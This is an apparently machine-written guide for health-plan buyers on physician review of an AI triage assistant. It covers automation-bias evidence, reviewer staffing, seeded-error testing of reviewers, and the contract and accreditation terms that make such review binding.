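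How reviewers are paid matters more than who pays them. A fee per case rewards fast approval, so they should be paid by the hour or shift. Their pay should never depend on the approval rate or on emergency visits avoided. Reviewers also need to be able to report a dangerous pattern directly to the plan's medical director without the vendor's permission.

### The comparison with nurse practitioners and physician assistants

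Vedadi and colleagues modeled g-AMIE on the way physicians already oversee other clinicians. In the United States, they write, some nurse practitioners work independently. Others have a written agreement with a physician that defines what they may do, sometimes with audits of their prescriptions or charts. Others work under direct supervision, in which the physician delegates specific tasks and stays nearby. The researchers consider g-AMIE closest to the written agreement.

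The written agreement used to supervise nurse practitioners is worth borrowing for AI because it makes the plan list what the AI may do alone, what it must hand off, and which named physician audits it. But supervision of nurse practitioners varies so much between states and employers that a vendor's promise to "supervise the AI like a nurse practitioner" specifies almost nothing.

The analogy also leaves out differences, most of which call for closer oversight of the AI. A nurse practitioner holds a license and answers to a board. A supervising physician learns a colleague's weaknesses over the years, and they change slowly, but an AI vendor can replace the model overnight, as the Boston team did halfway through its study. An AI's blind spot also recurs in every similar conversation across the plan, rather than affecting only one practice's patients, as a nurse practitioner's would.

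### When the physician and the AI disagree

Physician review is useful only if reviewers sometimes disagree with the AI, so a plan should specify beforehand who settles disagreements. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) find three answers in the literature: the clinician defers to the AI, the clinician overrules it, or a second clinician decides. They think each can be right in some situations but none works as a general rule.

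Their test case is a 75-year-old with a small clot in a minor artery of the lung, a history of bleeding in the gut and chronic kidney disease. An imaginary AI system that performs about as well as physicians recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The physician, Dr. Parker, prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Guidelines don't settle the question. The AI has compared this patient with similar patients who did best on the full dose, while Dr. Parker has listened to the patient, who had a bad experience with blood thinners and is afraid of bleeding again.

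The argument for deferring to the AI is that it has learned from many experts and may be more accurate than any one of them. But Dr. Parker would then have to give the patient a treatment without being able to explain the reasons for it. Overruling the AI is also risky, since it may have picked up a pattern that Dr. Parker missed. A second physician who reads only the file would add another opinion but not the patient's view, which the disagreement depends on. Pozzi and colleagues also point out that both sides may be wrong, or each partly right, and that a disagreement can usefully signal that the decision is uncertain.

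A philosophical paper can stop there, but a plan's night shift needs a rule. The following would fit the hypothetical assistant:

- **Urgency:** if the physician rates the case as more urgent than the AI does, the physician's advice goes out immediately. Lowering the AI's rating takes a second physician's agreement.
- **Diagnosis and treatment:** the reviewing physician decides and records the reason. If the disagreement could change the treatment of a serious condition, the physician speaks to the member first.
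- **Choices that depend on preferences:** the member decides after a conversation with a clinician, as Dr. Parker's patient should.
- **No decision in time:** the more cautious advice stands, and a physician calls the member.

Nobody from the vendor's product team or the plan's claims department should have a vote. The urgency rule will send some members to emergency departments unnecessarily, so the plan has to count those cases too. The software should keep the AI's original output beside the physician's version, because the vendor can't learn from a correction without seeing the mistake.

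### How many physicians the hypothetical plan needs

The assumed reading time is four minutes per conversation if the physician reads every one, and eight minutes if the physician sees only escalated cases, which are harder and may need a look at the member's record. A full-time job has about 2,080 paid hours a year, but vacation, training and breaks leave perhaps 1,600 for reviewing.

Reviewing all 100,000 conversations at four minutes each takes about 6,670 hours, or the work of 4.2 full-time physicians. Reviewing the 15,000 escalated conversations at eight minutes each takes 2,000 hours, or the work of 1.25 physicians.

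Researchers have timed several tasks that are similar but not identical to this one. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), clinicians took a median of 7 to 28 seconds, depending on the person, to assign one of four urgency levels to a reading from a patient's home monitor. They worked from a prepared summary, and the time excludes any search through the patient's chart. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026) reports that clinicians took about 3.6 minutes to draft a reply to a patient's message, and nurses about 6.4. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), complete video consultations between primary care physicians and actors averaged 9.3 minutes. The table also includes the 12-minute upper estimate for g-AMIE.

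| Time per case | What the time covers | Physicians for all 100,000 | Physicians for 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 seconds | Choosing an urgency level from a prepared summary | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3.6 minutes | Drafting a reply to a patient's message | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 minutes | Assumed, for reading everything | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| 8 minutes | Assumed, for escalated cases | 8.3 | 1.25 |
| 9.3 minutes | A complete video consultation | 9.7 | 1.5 |
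| 12 minutes | Editing and approving a g-AMIE note, at most | 12.5 | 1.9 |

The four-minute assumption seems too low if the physician has to edit a note and a message, though it may be fair if the reviewer only checks the urgency of a short chat. A vendor whose price implies 30 seconds per case is assuming the narrowest task in the table, and a plan that accepts this price shouldn't expect anyone to open the member's record. In the lower rows, where a review can take as long as a consultation, the physician could talk to the member instead and would learn more.

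These averages also leave out the cost of being available at night. Members write at all hours, and keeping one physician on duty for all 8,760 hours of the year takes about 5.5 full-time physicians, although the 15,000 escalated cases would fill only 23% of those hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, the review work costs $400,000 a year, or 80 cents per member, while continuous cover costs about $1.75 million, or $3.50 per member.

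Even then, one physician may not be enough on a busy evening. If five cases arrive together and each takes eight minutes, the last member waits 32 minutes for a review to start. A vendor that serves several plans can spread the cost of night cover across them and put more physicians on at peak times, which is a good reason to buy the service instead of building it. A plan could instead staff the queue only during the day and give members with a danger symptom emergency advice at night. That is cheaper for the plan, but some members will make hospital trips that a physician could have prevented. The buyer should ask how many physicians are on duty at each hour, which states their licenses cover and how long the longest wait was in the past month.

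## Testing whether the reviewers catch errors

A vendor can have licensed physicians on duty at all hours and still provide almost no review. Over two months in 2022, doctors at the insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined. An algorithm called PXDX flagged claims whose diagnosis wasn't one Cigna accepted for the test or procedure. Doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, which one former Cigna doctor said took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

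PXDX worked from a list and was used for coverage decisions about care that patients had already received, so it had little in common with a chatbot. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it built the system to speed up payment. The records still show what nominal review looks like. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 20,000 hours at four minutes each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which is about 40 hours' work at the average speed. Because a doctor signed every denial, a monthly report on the share of denials with a physician's signature would have shown 100%.

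Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared cases, but speed does not measure whether denials were correct. Appeals were unlikely to expose many wrong denials, since the company estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. One who did, a physician, contested the denial of a $350 vitamin D test until an outside reviewer found the test justified, seven months after it was done. Insurance Journal (2023) reported a class action alleging that Cigna broke a California law requiring it to examine claims individually. AMA delegates called on insurers to have a person examine the patient's records before denying care.

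A plan that buys clinical AI can check a vendor's logs for the same signs: batch approvals, unopened records, reviews that last only a few seconds and targets that reward speed. Logs without these signs are not enough, because a physician can spend five minutes on a case and still approve the wrong advice.

### Why attentive physicians accept wrong advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of automation bias, which are overlooking problems that the system fails to flag and acting on its incorrect advice. A triage reviewer makes the first mistake if the AI's summary leaves out a symptom and the reviewer doesn't check the transcript for it. The reviewer makes the second mistake by reading about the symptom but still agreeing with the AI's incorrect advice to "book an appointment this week."

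Long before chatbots, studies of computer-aided detection found that wrong prompts from the software made readers miss cancers they had found unaided, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). In a later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

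The word "automation" may be misleading here. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice that people had written, and labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the physicians less accurate, whatever its label. A vendor therefore wouldn't solve the problem by having a nurse write the drafts.

Explaining the AI's predictions doesn't reliably help clinicians catch its errors either. In a randomized study of 457 clinicians by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, to 61.7%. Accuracy was 63.9% when the AI's predictions came with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

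Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify*, tested a tool closer to the assistants that plans now buy. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unchanged, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Graders scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in.

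*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians who received sound AI recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points. Part of the gap is the lost benefit of good advice, and because no group worked without AI, the trial can't measure how far flawed advice pulled physicians below their unaided level. But the average also understates the effect of flawed advice, since half of the cases in the flawed-advice group came with sound advice, and only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician.

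*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy in a successor trial. In it, 72 physicians worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating from three other language models, shown with a colored traffic light. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A vendor could add such a rating cheaply, but the trial doesn't show which of the two cues helped, and a green light beside a wrong answer might do harm.

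That worry has some support. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested an AI that cites sources for its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They then saw the AI's answers and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answers, and could change their own initial answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

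In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 31 of them (64.6%), so they weren't deferring blindly. They kept it in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought no source supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small and the questions were multiple choice, but a buyer should be wary of a review screen that shows a guideline link beside every draft. The link helps when the AI is right, but it may make reviewers less likely to catch the AI's errors.

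Some evidence is more favorable. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to the AI more than physicians did. Experience seems to protect physicians in some tasks but only partly in others, so a plan can't infer from reviewers' experience how often they will catch errors.

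### Errors that the physician would have made anyway

Reviewers can miss an AI error because they would have got the case wrong on their own, not only because they defer to the AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of them. The pathologists reached the correct diagnosis in 26 of the 120 and the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 93. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist was also wrong without AI. In the other 12, the pathologist switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

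A researcher would call this weak evidence of automation bias, but it is still bad news for a buyer, because review corrected only about a fifth of the AI's errors. Cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for reviewers too, and training reviewers to be more skeptical won't help if they don't know the answer.

Evidence from routine care is scarcer. Before the Kenyan trial of AI assistance in primary care, reviewers looked at 1,469 patient encounters in 16 clinics and found actively harmful AI recommendations in 115. Clinicians kept 48 of those recommendations out of their final notes, but the other 67 appeared there, according to *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026).

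| Setting | What counts as stopping the AI's error | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | Correct rating despite a wrong suggestion | 45.5% |
| Dermatology questions | Physician keeps a right answer when the AI is wrong | 64.6% |
| Lung pathology | Correct final diagnosis when the AI is wrong | 21.7% |
| Primary care in Kenya | Harmful recommendation stays out of the final notes | 41.7% |

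The four figures measure different things, and none comes from a physician reviewing triage advice in a queue. Still, they suggest that the 60% catch rate assumed so far for the hypothetical plan is on the optimistic side, and that a vendor who promises 95% should have to prove it.

It is unclear how much a tight schedule adds to the problem. An editorial accompanying the study by Jabbour and colleagues predicts that time pressure will make these errors worse, while *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes the evidence as ambiguous and says the effect may depend on the task. A test should therefore have the vendor's reviewers work at their usual speed.

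### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who is good at catching errors this year may be worse at it in three years. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues cite a 2025 study of endoscopists who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, was 6.0 percentage points lower. Ong and colleagues, who include doctors and flight-safety staff from Lufthansa, call this a potential dependency effect. Spotting a growth on a screen is a different skill from reading a conversation, so a health plan can't infer much from the size of the drop, but a similar dependency could develop in any reviewer who rarely has to reach a judgment alone.

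Airlines faced this problem decades earlier. Automation made flying safer, but some pilots became so used to following the magenta line on their displays that they lost the confidence to fly by hand. In 2013 the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on the automatic throttle to hold their speed as they approached San Francisco, but they had set it wrongly and didn't notice. The plane became too slow to stay in the air and crashed. Like physicians who approve AI drafts, the pilots were supervising a system that nearly always worked.

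Airlines responded by giving pilots regular practice. They encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions are easy, and European rules require 48 hours in a simulator every three years. Pilots also write down altitude, fuel and time at intervals and compare them with the flight plan, which forces them to look. For medicine, Ong and colleagues suggest a minimum amount of work without AI, simulations in which the AI fails, and "surprise breaks" from the software.

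The comparison is imperfect. An automatic landing system has a stated maximum crosswind, and pilots may not use it in stronger crosswinds. A language model has no such certified limit, and its wrong answers can sound as confident as its correct ones.

A triage vendor could copy the practice requirement with little extra work, since physicians already have to read the escalated conversations. In one of every 20 cases, the software would hide the AI's urgency rating until the physician had entered their own. The hypothetical plan's 15,000 escalated conversations a year would yield 750 unaided judgments. If these get worse from one year to the next, the plan will see it.

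### Four conditions that a buyer can check

In a 2026 comment in npj Digital Medicine, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argue that a clinician's involvement isn't enough to make oversight meaningful. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists their four conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and the practical ability to intervene. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, calls the second condition "cognitive space", which is a little broader, since a reviewer who has five minutes per case but is also answering a phone line lacks it.

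A vendor will readily agree to all four in principle, so the buyer should ask to see something for each.

| Condition | What to ask for | Sign that it isn't met |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A look at the review screen during a real shift, and a reviewer's own account of the serious errors this AI makes most often | The screen shows only the AI's summary, or the reviewer can't describe a recent error |
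| Time | The time from opening to decision for every case in a month, by reviewer and hour | Many approvals share a time stamp, or reviewers decide faster than anyone could read the transcript |
| Authority | The last 20 outputs that reviewers changed, what happened next, and the reviewers' performance targets | A manager has to approve changes, or the targets reward speed or agreement |
| Ability to intervene | A drill in which a reviewer stops a message and phones the member | The message has already gone, or the reviewer has no number to call |

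At 250 words a minute, a 1,000-word transcript takes four minutes to read. If the median decision takes 40 seconds, most reviewers are approving conversations they haven't read in full.

Other lists add conditions worth checking. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) includes the overseer's self-control and intentions. These matter because Cigna's doctors presumably had the formal authority to reject a denial but received monthly scorecards on speed. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* requires that clinicians can continue safely when the system is unavailable. In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, asks for manageable caseloads and for reviewers who are independent and can influence senior decisions.

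These conditions are necessary, but they don't guarantee that reviewers will catch errors. The physicians in Qazi's trial had training, more than 12 minutes per case and complete freedom to reject the AI's advice, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. The plan therefore has to measure directly how often reviewers catch errors.

### Running a seeded-error test

A seeded-error test puts known wrong outputs among ordinary ones and counts how many the reviewers catch. Qazi and his successors did this in trials with written cases. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend testing how users respond to incorrect advice before launch, using indicators such as agreement with wrong advice, overrides and time spent verifying. They also want thresholds set in advance, but they describe their controls as safeguards still to be tested, so the method is not yet a validated standard. The ICO suggests a similar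 test, which it calls "mystery shopping".

For the hypothetical plan, the test could run as follows:

1. Define a catch and set the pass mark before anyone sees a result. A reviewer catches an undertriaged emergency by raising the advice to the right level, or by phoning the member, before the deadline for releasing the message. A note in the file doesn't count if the message still tells the member to wait.
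2. Choose errors by severity, starting with those that could kill or disable someone within hours. The best source is the product's own past mistakes. Published failures come next, such as the asthma attack in which ChatGPT Health noted a warning sign and explained it away. Two physicians from outside the vendor should agree on the right answer to each case.
3. Vary the way the error appears, so that the test includes omissions as well as false statements, and wrong advice with a convincing citation.
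4. Mix 100 seeded errors with 1,900 other conversations in the usual queue, across ordinary shifts that include nights and weekends. Among the 1,900, include 100 emergencies that the AI recognized correctly, to measure how often reviewers spoil a right answer.
5. Tell reviewers that tests take place, but not when, and not which cases are seeded. The vendor's managers shouldn't know either, so the plan keeps the list.
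6. Keep the test away from real patients. The software has to block seeded messages from going out, a tester should answer if the reviewer phones the "member", and real cases should go first if the queue builds up.
7. Record catches, false alarms and time for each case, and break them down by type of error, reviewer and hour.

Before adoption, the plan has no review queue of its own, so it can use old conversations with the names removed, or the vendor can add the cases to the work its reviewers do for another client, if that client agrees. Reviewing 2,000 cases at eight minutes each takes 267 hours, which costs about $53,000 at the $200 an hour assumed earlier for physicians.

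Dangerous and trivial errors need separate scores. Suppose a test included 50 dangerous errors and 50 trivial ones, such as a wrong clinic phone number. A team that caught all the trivial errors but only 30 of the dangerous ones would score 80% overall, the same as a team that caught 40 of each.

Many of the errors on the list should be omissions. *For the record*, a review, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, but warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* also finds missing information harder to detect than invented information. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) found the same weakness in a task similar to a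 health plan's. The AI-drafted replies that clinicians used had a 60% lower error rate (0.27 errors per draft, down from 0.69), but missed escalations and missing safety instructions made up a larger share of the errors in those drafts. The clinicians filtered out bad drafts fairly well but let through the kind of error that a health plan most needs them to catch.

### What 80 out of 100 means

Suppose the vendor's reviewers catch 80 of the 100 seeded emergencies, divided like this:

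| How the error appears | Seeded | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| The advice plainly contradicts a danger symptom in the transcript | 40 | 38 |
| The AI mentions the symptom but explains it away | 30 | 25 |
| The AI's summary omits a symptom that is in the transcript | 20 | 14 |
| The AI never asked about the symptom | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

The result is an estimate, because another 100 errors would have given a slightly different count. The 95% interval runs from about 71% to 87%. If physicians review every conversation before release and catch 80% of errors, they still miss 40 of the hypothetical plan's 200 undertriaged emergencies each year. Given the interval, they could miss between 27 and 58.

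Under the symptom rule, physicians see only 160 of the 200. They would catch 128 and miss 32. Adding the 40 they never see would bring the total missed to 72. Perfect reviewers would cut that total to 40, as would a perfect symptom list with the same reviewers, so the plan can start with whichever is easier to improve.

Reviewers' mistaken corrections can matter as much as the errors they catch. Suppose they wrongly downgrade 2 of the 100 emergencies that the AI had recognized, the same 2% rate assumed earlier. If every conversation went through review, that would add 36 missed emergencies a year to the 40. But the interval for 2 out of 100 is about 0.6% to 7%, or 10 to 126 of the plan's 1,800 such emergencies. A test of this size can't rule out that review undoes most of its benefit, which strengthens the case for requiring the second physician's agreement before anyone lowers the urgency.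 Reviewers may also raise the urgency of harmless complaints. The test should count those cases separately, because they take up members' time and money but seldom endanger them.

A smaller test costs less but gives a much less precise estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch 16 of 20, the confidence interval runs from 58% to 92%, so the team could be poor or excellent. If they catch 320 of 400, it narrows to between 76% and 84%. The pass mark has to allow for this uncertainty. For reasonable confidence that the true rate is at least 80%, a plan should require reviewers to catch at least 88 of 100 errors.

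The average can also hide differences between reviewers. If ten physicians each see ten of the errors, eight of them might catch nine each and the other two only four each, which still adds up to 80. Members whose cases go to those two get much weaker protection. Ten errors are too few to judge a physician by, since the confidence interval for four out of ten runs from 17% to 69%, but a score that low is enough to justify retraining and a second test. If reviewers differ this much, the interval for the whole team is also wider than the simple calculation gives.

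### How a test can flatter the reviewers

The mix of errors affects the score more than a buyer might expect. In the invented results, reviewers caught 95% of the plain contradictions but only 30% of the errors in which the AI never asked a needed question. Suppose the product's real errors were 10% plain contradictions and 30% each of the other three types. At the same catch rates for each type, the reviewers would catch about 65% of the errors overall, and 71 of the 200 undertriaged emergencies would get through instead of 40. Even an honest vendor will tend to write test cases with obvious errors, because those are easier to invent.

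Invented errors can also be too easy to catch. If a tester takes a simple case and changes the AI's correct advice to something wrong, any competent physician can see the mistake. The AI's natural errors occur more often in cases that physicians also find difficult, as in the lung pathology trial. At least half of the seeded errors should therefore be mistakes the product really made, and testers should score these separately.

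Errors are also more frequent in the test than in real work, which makes it easier for reviewers to stay alert. One test case in 20 contains a seeded error, so at eight minutes a case a reviewer meets one about every two hours and 40 minutes. If the same reviewer read all of the plan's conversations at four minutes each, they would meet a real undertriaged emergency once every 33 hours, or nearly a working week. The plan could seed errors at the rate found in its danger-symptom queue, one in 44, but the test would then need 4,400 cases and cost about $117,000. It would be cheaper to spread the 100 errors over several months of ordinary work after launch, and to treat the result before adoption as an upper estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch.

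Reviewers may also come to trust the AI more over time, and check it less closely after six months of good advice than they did in the first week. Dratsch and colleagues needed only ten correct suggestions to establish trust. The vendor may also assign its best physicians to the test, on quiet afternoons, unless the test plan specifies the shifts and includes everyone who will do the reviewing.

A test can also underestimate the reviewers. If they have only an old transcript, they can't phone the member or open a medical record, and those steps may be what would have revealed the emergency. This might explain some of the seven missed cases in the last row of the invented results. The test is fairer to the physicians if a tester plays the member on the phone and a prepared medical record is available, and it then also shows whether they would call.

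## Putting the requirement into the vendor assessment and the contract

A vendor can pass a seeded-error test in March and replace half of its reviewers in April, and the plan may never hear about it unless the contract requires notice. The plan therefore has to make its decisions about functions, reviewers and tests into contractual obligations, and it has the most bargaining power before it chooses a vendor.

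### The order of work

1. Send each vendor written questions, along with the review clause the plan intends to use. A vendor that won't accept the clause can then drop out before anyone pays for a pilot.
2. Ask for the evidence behind the answers, such as logs, test results, staff rosters and insurance certificates.
3. Set the pass marks, run the seeded-error test, and then run a pilot with a limited number of members.
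4. Settle the contract, and attach the vendor's written answers to it as promises.
5. Have one named person at the plan, normally the medical director, accept or refuse the product in writing.

The pilot can't replace the seeded-error test. If the hypothetical plan gives the assistant to 50,000 members for three months, they will hold about 2,500 conversations at the assumed rates. Of these, 175 will need a physician's approval before release, which is enough to show whether physicians answer on time. Only five will be undertriaged emergencies, too few to judge how well reviewers catch errors.

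| What the plan checks | How | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors that reviewers catch | Seeded-error test | At least 88 of 100 |
| Correctly recognized emergencies that reviewers downgrade | Seeded-error test | No more than 2 of 100 |
| Danger symptoms that come up during an administrative chat | 50 scripted conversations | Triage rules start in all 50 |
| Time until a physician decides | Pilot | No more than 3 of 175 cases over 20 minutes |
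| Outputs that skipped a required review | Pilot | None |

### Ten questions for the vendor

The Health Sector Coordinating Council offers buyers 69 questions specific to AI, a few of which concern review. One is about how the vendor maintains human oversight, including overrides. Another covers which clinical decisions the AI makes without a person, and when staff can bypass human review. Both questions address the right subjects, but a vendor could answer them with general assurances. The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025), written with physicians from several specialties, treats the lack of a clear statement on required clinical oversight as a warning sign.

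It is better to ask for something the plan can check. The answers below are invented.

| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which functions does a physician review, and when? | A list of functions, with the form of review beside each | "Physicians oversee everything our AI does" |
| When can an output reach a member without that review? | "When the queue is too long. It happened 41 times last month, and here is the log" | "That can't happen" |
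| What sends a case to a physician? | A symptom list, the member's request, random sampling and the AI's own rating, with a count for each | "The AI knows when it needs help" |
| Who are the reviewers, and how do you pay them? | Names, specialties and license states; pay by the shift | "US-trained clinicians", paid by the case |
| How many known errors did they catch in the last test? | Counts by type of error, from a test that an outsider designed | "Our physicians agree with the AI 99% of the time" |
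| How long do members wait? | Physicians on duty at each hour, and last month's longest wait | An average response time |
| What changed after a physician's last serious correction? | The correction, the fix and a repeat test, all dated | "Feedback is central to our culture" |
| Which model do members talk to, and who approves a new one? | A version number, a notice period and the plan's right to refuse | "You always get the latest model" |
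| How does a member reach a physician or dispute advice? | A button in every conversation, and figures on its use | "Members can call customer service" |
| Who pays if the advice harms a member? | An indemnity, a dollar limit and an insurance certificate | "The physician makes the final decision" |

With a 99% agreement rate, reviewers would miss more than half of the hypothetical plan's undertriaged emergencies. Reviewers who agree with the AI in 99% of the plan's 7,000 danger-symptom cases change only 70 of them. Since 160 of the 7,000 are undertriaged emergencies, at least 90 emergencies remain undertriaged after review.

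A young vendor may have no test results yet. Saying so is better than giving an agreement rate, because the plan can run the test itself.

### What the vendor should disclose

The Health AI Partnership, a collaborative coordinated from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, has published a free list of what vendors should disclose before a sale. Healthcare Innovation's *Collaborative Develops AI Vendor Disclosure Framework* describes the list's five domains. The framework covers AI systems and is written for health systems that buy them, so a health plan has to add its own questions about the physicians.

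| Domain | What the vendor discloses about the AI | What a plan should add about review |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and intended use | Functions, uses and the people affected | The form of review for each function |
| Performance and compliance | Metrics, possible biases, risks and regulatory standing | Error rates before and after physicians' review |
| Data stewardship | Security, data quality, secondary use and retention | Who may use physicians' corrections, and for what |
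| Integration requirements | Total cost, technical needs and timelines | Physician hours included in the price; access to members' records |
| Lifecycle management | Support, monitoring and maintenance after launch | Who retests the reviewers after a model change |

Many vendors will instead offer a model card, a short standard summary of how a developer built and tested an AI system. Mark Sendak, who helped develop the framework, thinks model cards are useful to front-line clinicians but not enough to base a purchase on. He runs a company that wants to curate a marketplace of proven healthcare AI, so he benefits if buyers examine products more closely. He is still right, because a plan learns nothing from a model card about the people checking the model.

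For triage, the performance figure to ask for is sensitivity, the share of true emergencies that the AI recognizes. The American Medical Association wants emergency triage tools to favor sensitivity even if this causes some false alarms. The hypothetical assistant's sensitivity is the 90% figure, not the 99.8% figure.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) has also moved from stating principles to advising on purchasing. CHAI (2026) released eight governance playbooks on 27 May, after workshops and working groups with more than 150 people. One covers third-party management, the oversight of outside vendors. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a July presentation, lists that playbook's subjects as due diligence, contract terms on transparency, performance reviews, data sharing with subcontractors, and rights to audit the vendor and leave the contract. Organizations can start by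 listing their AI vendors, adding AI terms to contracts, requiring transparency about training data, and scheduling yearly reviews. The playbook includes sample contract addendums from Mercy and Kaiser Permanente. Kaiser's is worth reading first because Kaiser runs a health plan as well as hospitals.

CHAI's risk tool rates a product as low risk on human involvement if a relevant expert always reviews the output before anyone acts, medium if review is optional, and high if no provider ever reviews it. Cigna's doctors signed every denial, so a buyer who looked only at signatures could have rated that process low risk. A plan should give a vendor the low rating only after its reviewers have passed a test.

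### What a certificate proves

Vendors may also offer certificates as evidence. The Joint Commission launched its certification for responsible use of AI about a week after CHAI released the playbooks. It is open to hospitals and health systems and covers governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and training, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) notes that the program does not evaluate individual AI products or the uses they are suited to. If a vendor cites a hospital customer's certificate, it therefore shows only that the hospital has a process for managing AI.

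URAC, a nonprofit accreditor, comes closer because both sides of the purchase can apply. *URAC Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (AIHC) Accreditation* (Griffin, 2026) lists payers among the eligible users of AI and vendors among the developers. Users have to test and monitor the AI in their own setting and check that it suits their population. Developers have to address drift (changes in performance over time) and disclose limitations. None of the standards' headings mentions clinicians reviewing individual outputs, and URAC warns that accreditation doesn't certify that an AI system is safe or effective. The first three organizations earned the accreditation in August 2026. None is a health plan, though one of them, Guidehealth, uses AI to help health plans connect patients with care programs (URAC, 2026).

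The closest fit comes from the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), whose accredited health plans cover more than 180 million Americans. NCQA's *Health Plan Accreditation 201*, a training course, covers new AI standards for surveys that start in July 2027. In the draft that NCQA (2025) released for comment, a plan must:

- define which uses of AI it does and doesn't permit without a human in the loop
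- assess the risk of each use
- have a governing body approve each use before launch
- retest the AI after any modification
- find the root cause of performance problems
- have a process for telling members about critical errors

The draft always requires a person for only two uses, denials based on medical necessity and decisions on appeals. It leaves triage to the plan. It covers case management, including health advice, so a member-facing assistant could well fall under it. In the first year, NCQA intended to give plans points for submitting evidence without scoring its content. In June 2026, it also proposed that plans be able to explain AI output in individual coverage reviews, according to its *Overview of Proposed Updates to Health Plan Accreditation Standards* (2026).

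No accreditor will tell a plan whether a vendor's physicians catch errors. But a medical director can use the NCQA standards to make a practical case for the requirement within the plan, because the records that prove physician review will also be useful in the accreditation survey. The contract has to entitle the plan to those records.

### What the sample contract leaves out

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide includes 17 sample clauses, none of which requires clinician review. The council's cybersecurity group produced the guide for healthcare organizations in general, many of which already employ clinicians. The omission matters more to a plan that has to buy clinicians' services along with the AI. Asking about oversight in the vendor assessment isn't enough, because the vendor's answers may not be binding unless the contract includes them.

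The sample is otherwise a good base. Its numbers are placeholders for negotiation.

| Subject | What the sample provides | What a plan should change |
|---|---|---|
| Going live | Launch after the pilot needs the vendor's written approval | Require the approval of the plan's medical director |
| Updates | 30 days' notice, testing before release, and the customer's right to delay, reject or reverse an update | Retest the reviewers after any update that affects triage |
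| Audit | An audit on 30 days' notice | Add access to review logs, and seeded-error tests without notice |
| Performance | 99.9% uptime and a minimum accuracy, with credits for lost uptime | Count the service as down when no physician is on duty |
| Incidents | Notice within 2 hours if critical, otherwise 24 | Define an emergency that both the AI and the reviewer missed as critical |
| Drift | Notice within 48 hours if performance falls by an agreed amount, and retesting at least yearly | Apply the same terms to the reviewers' catch rate |

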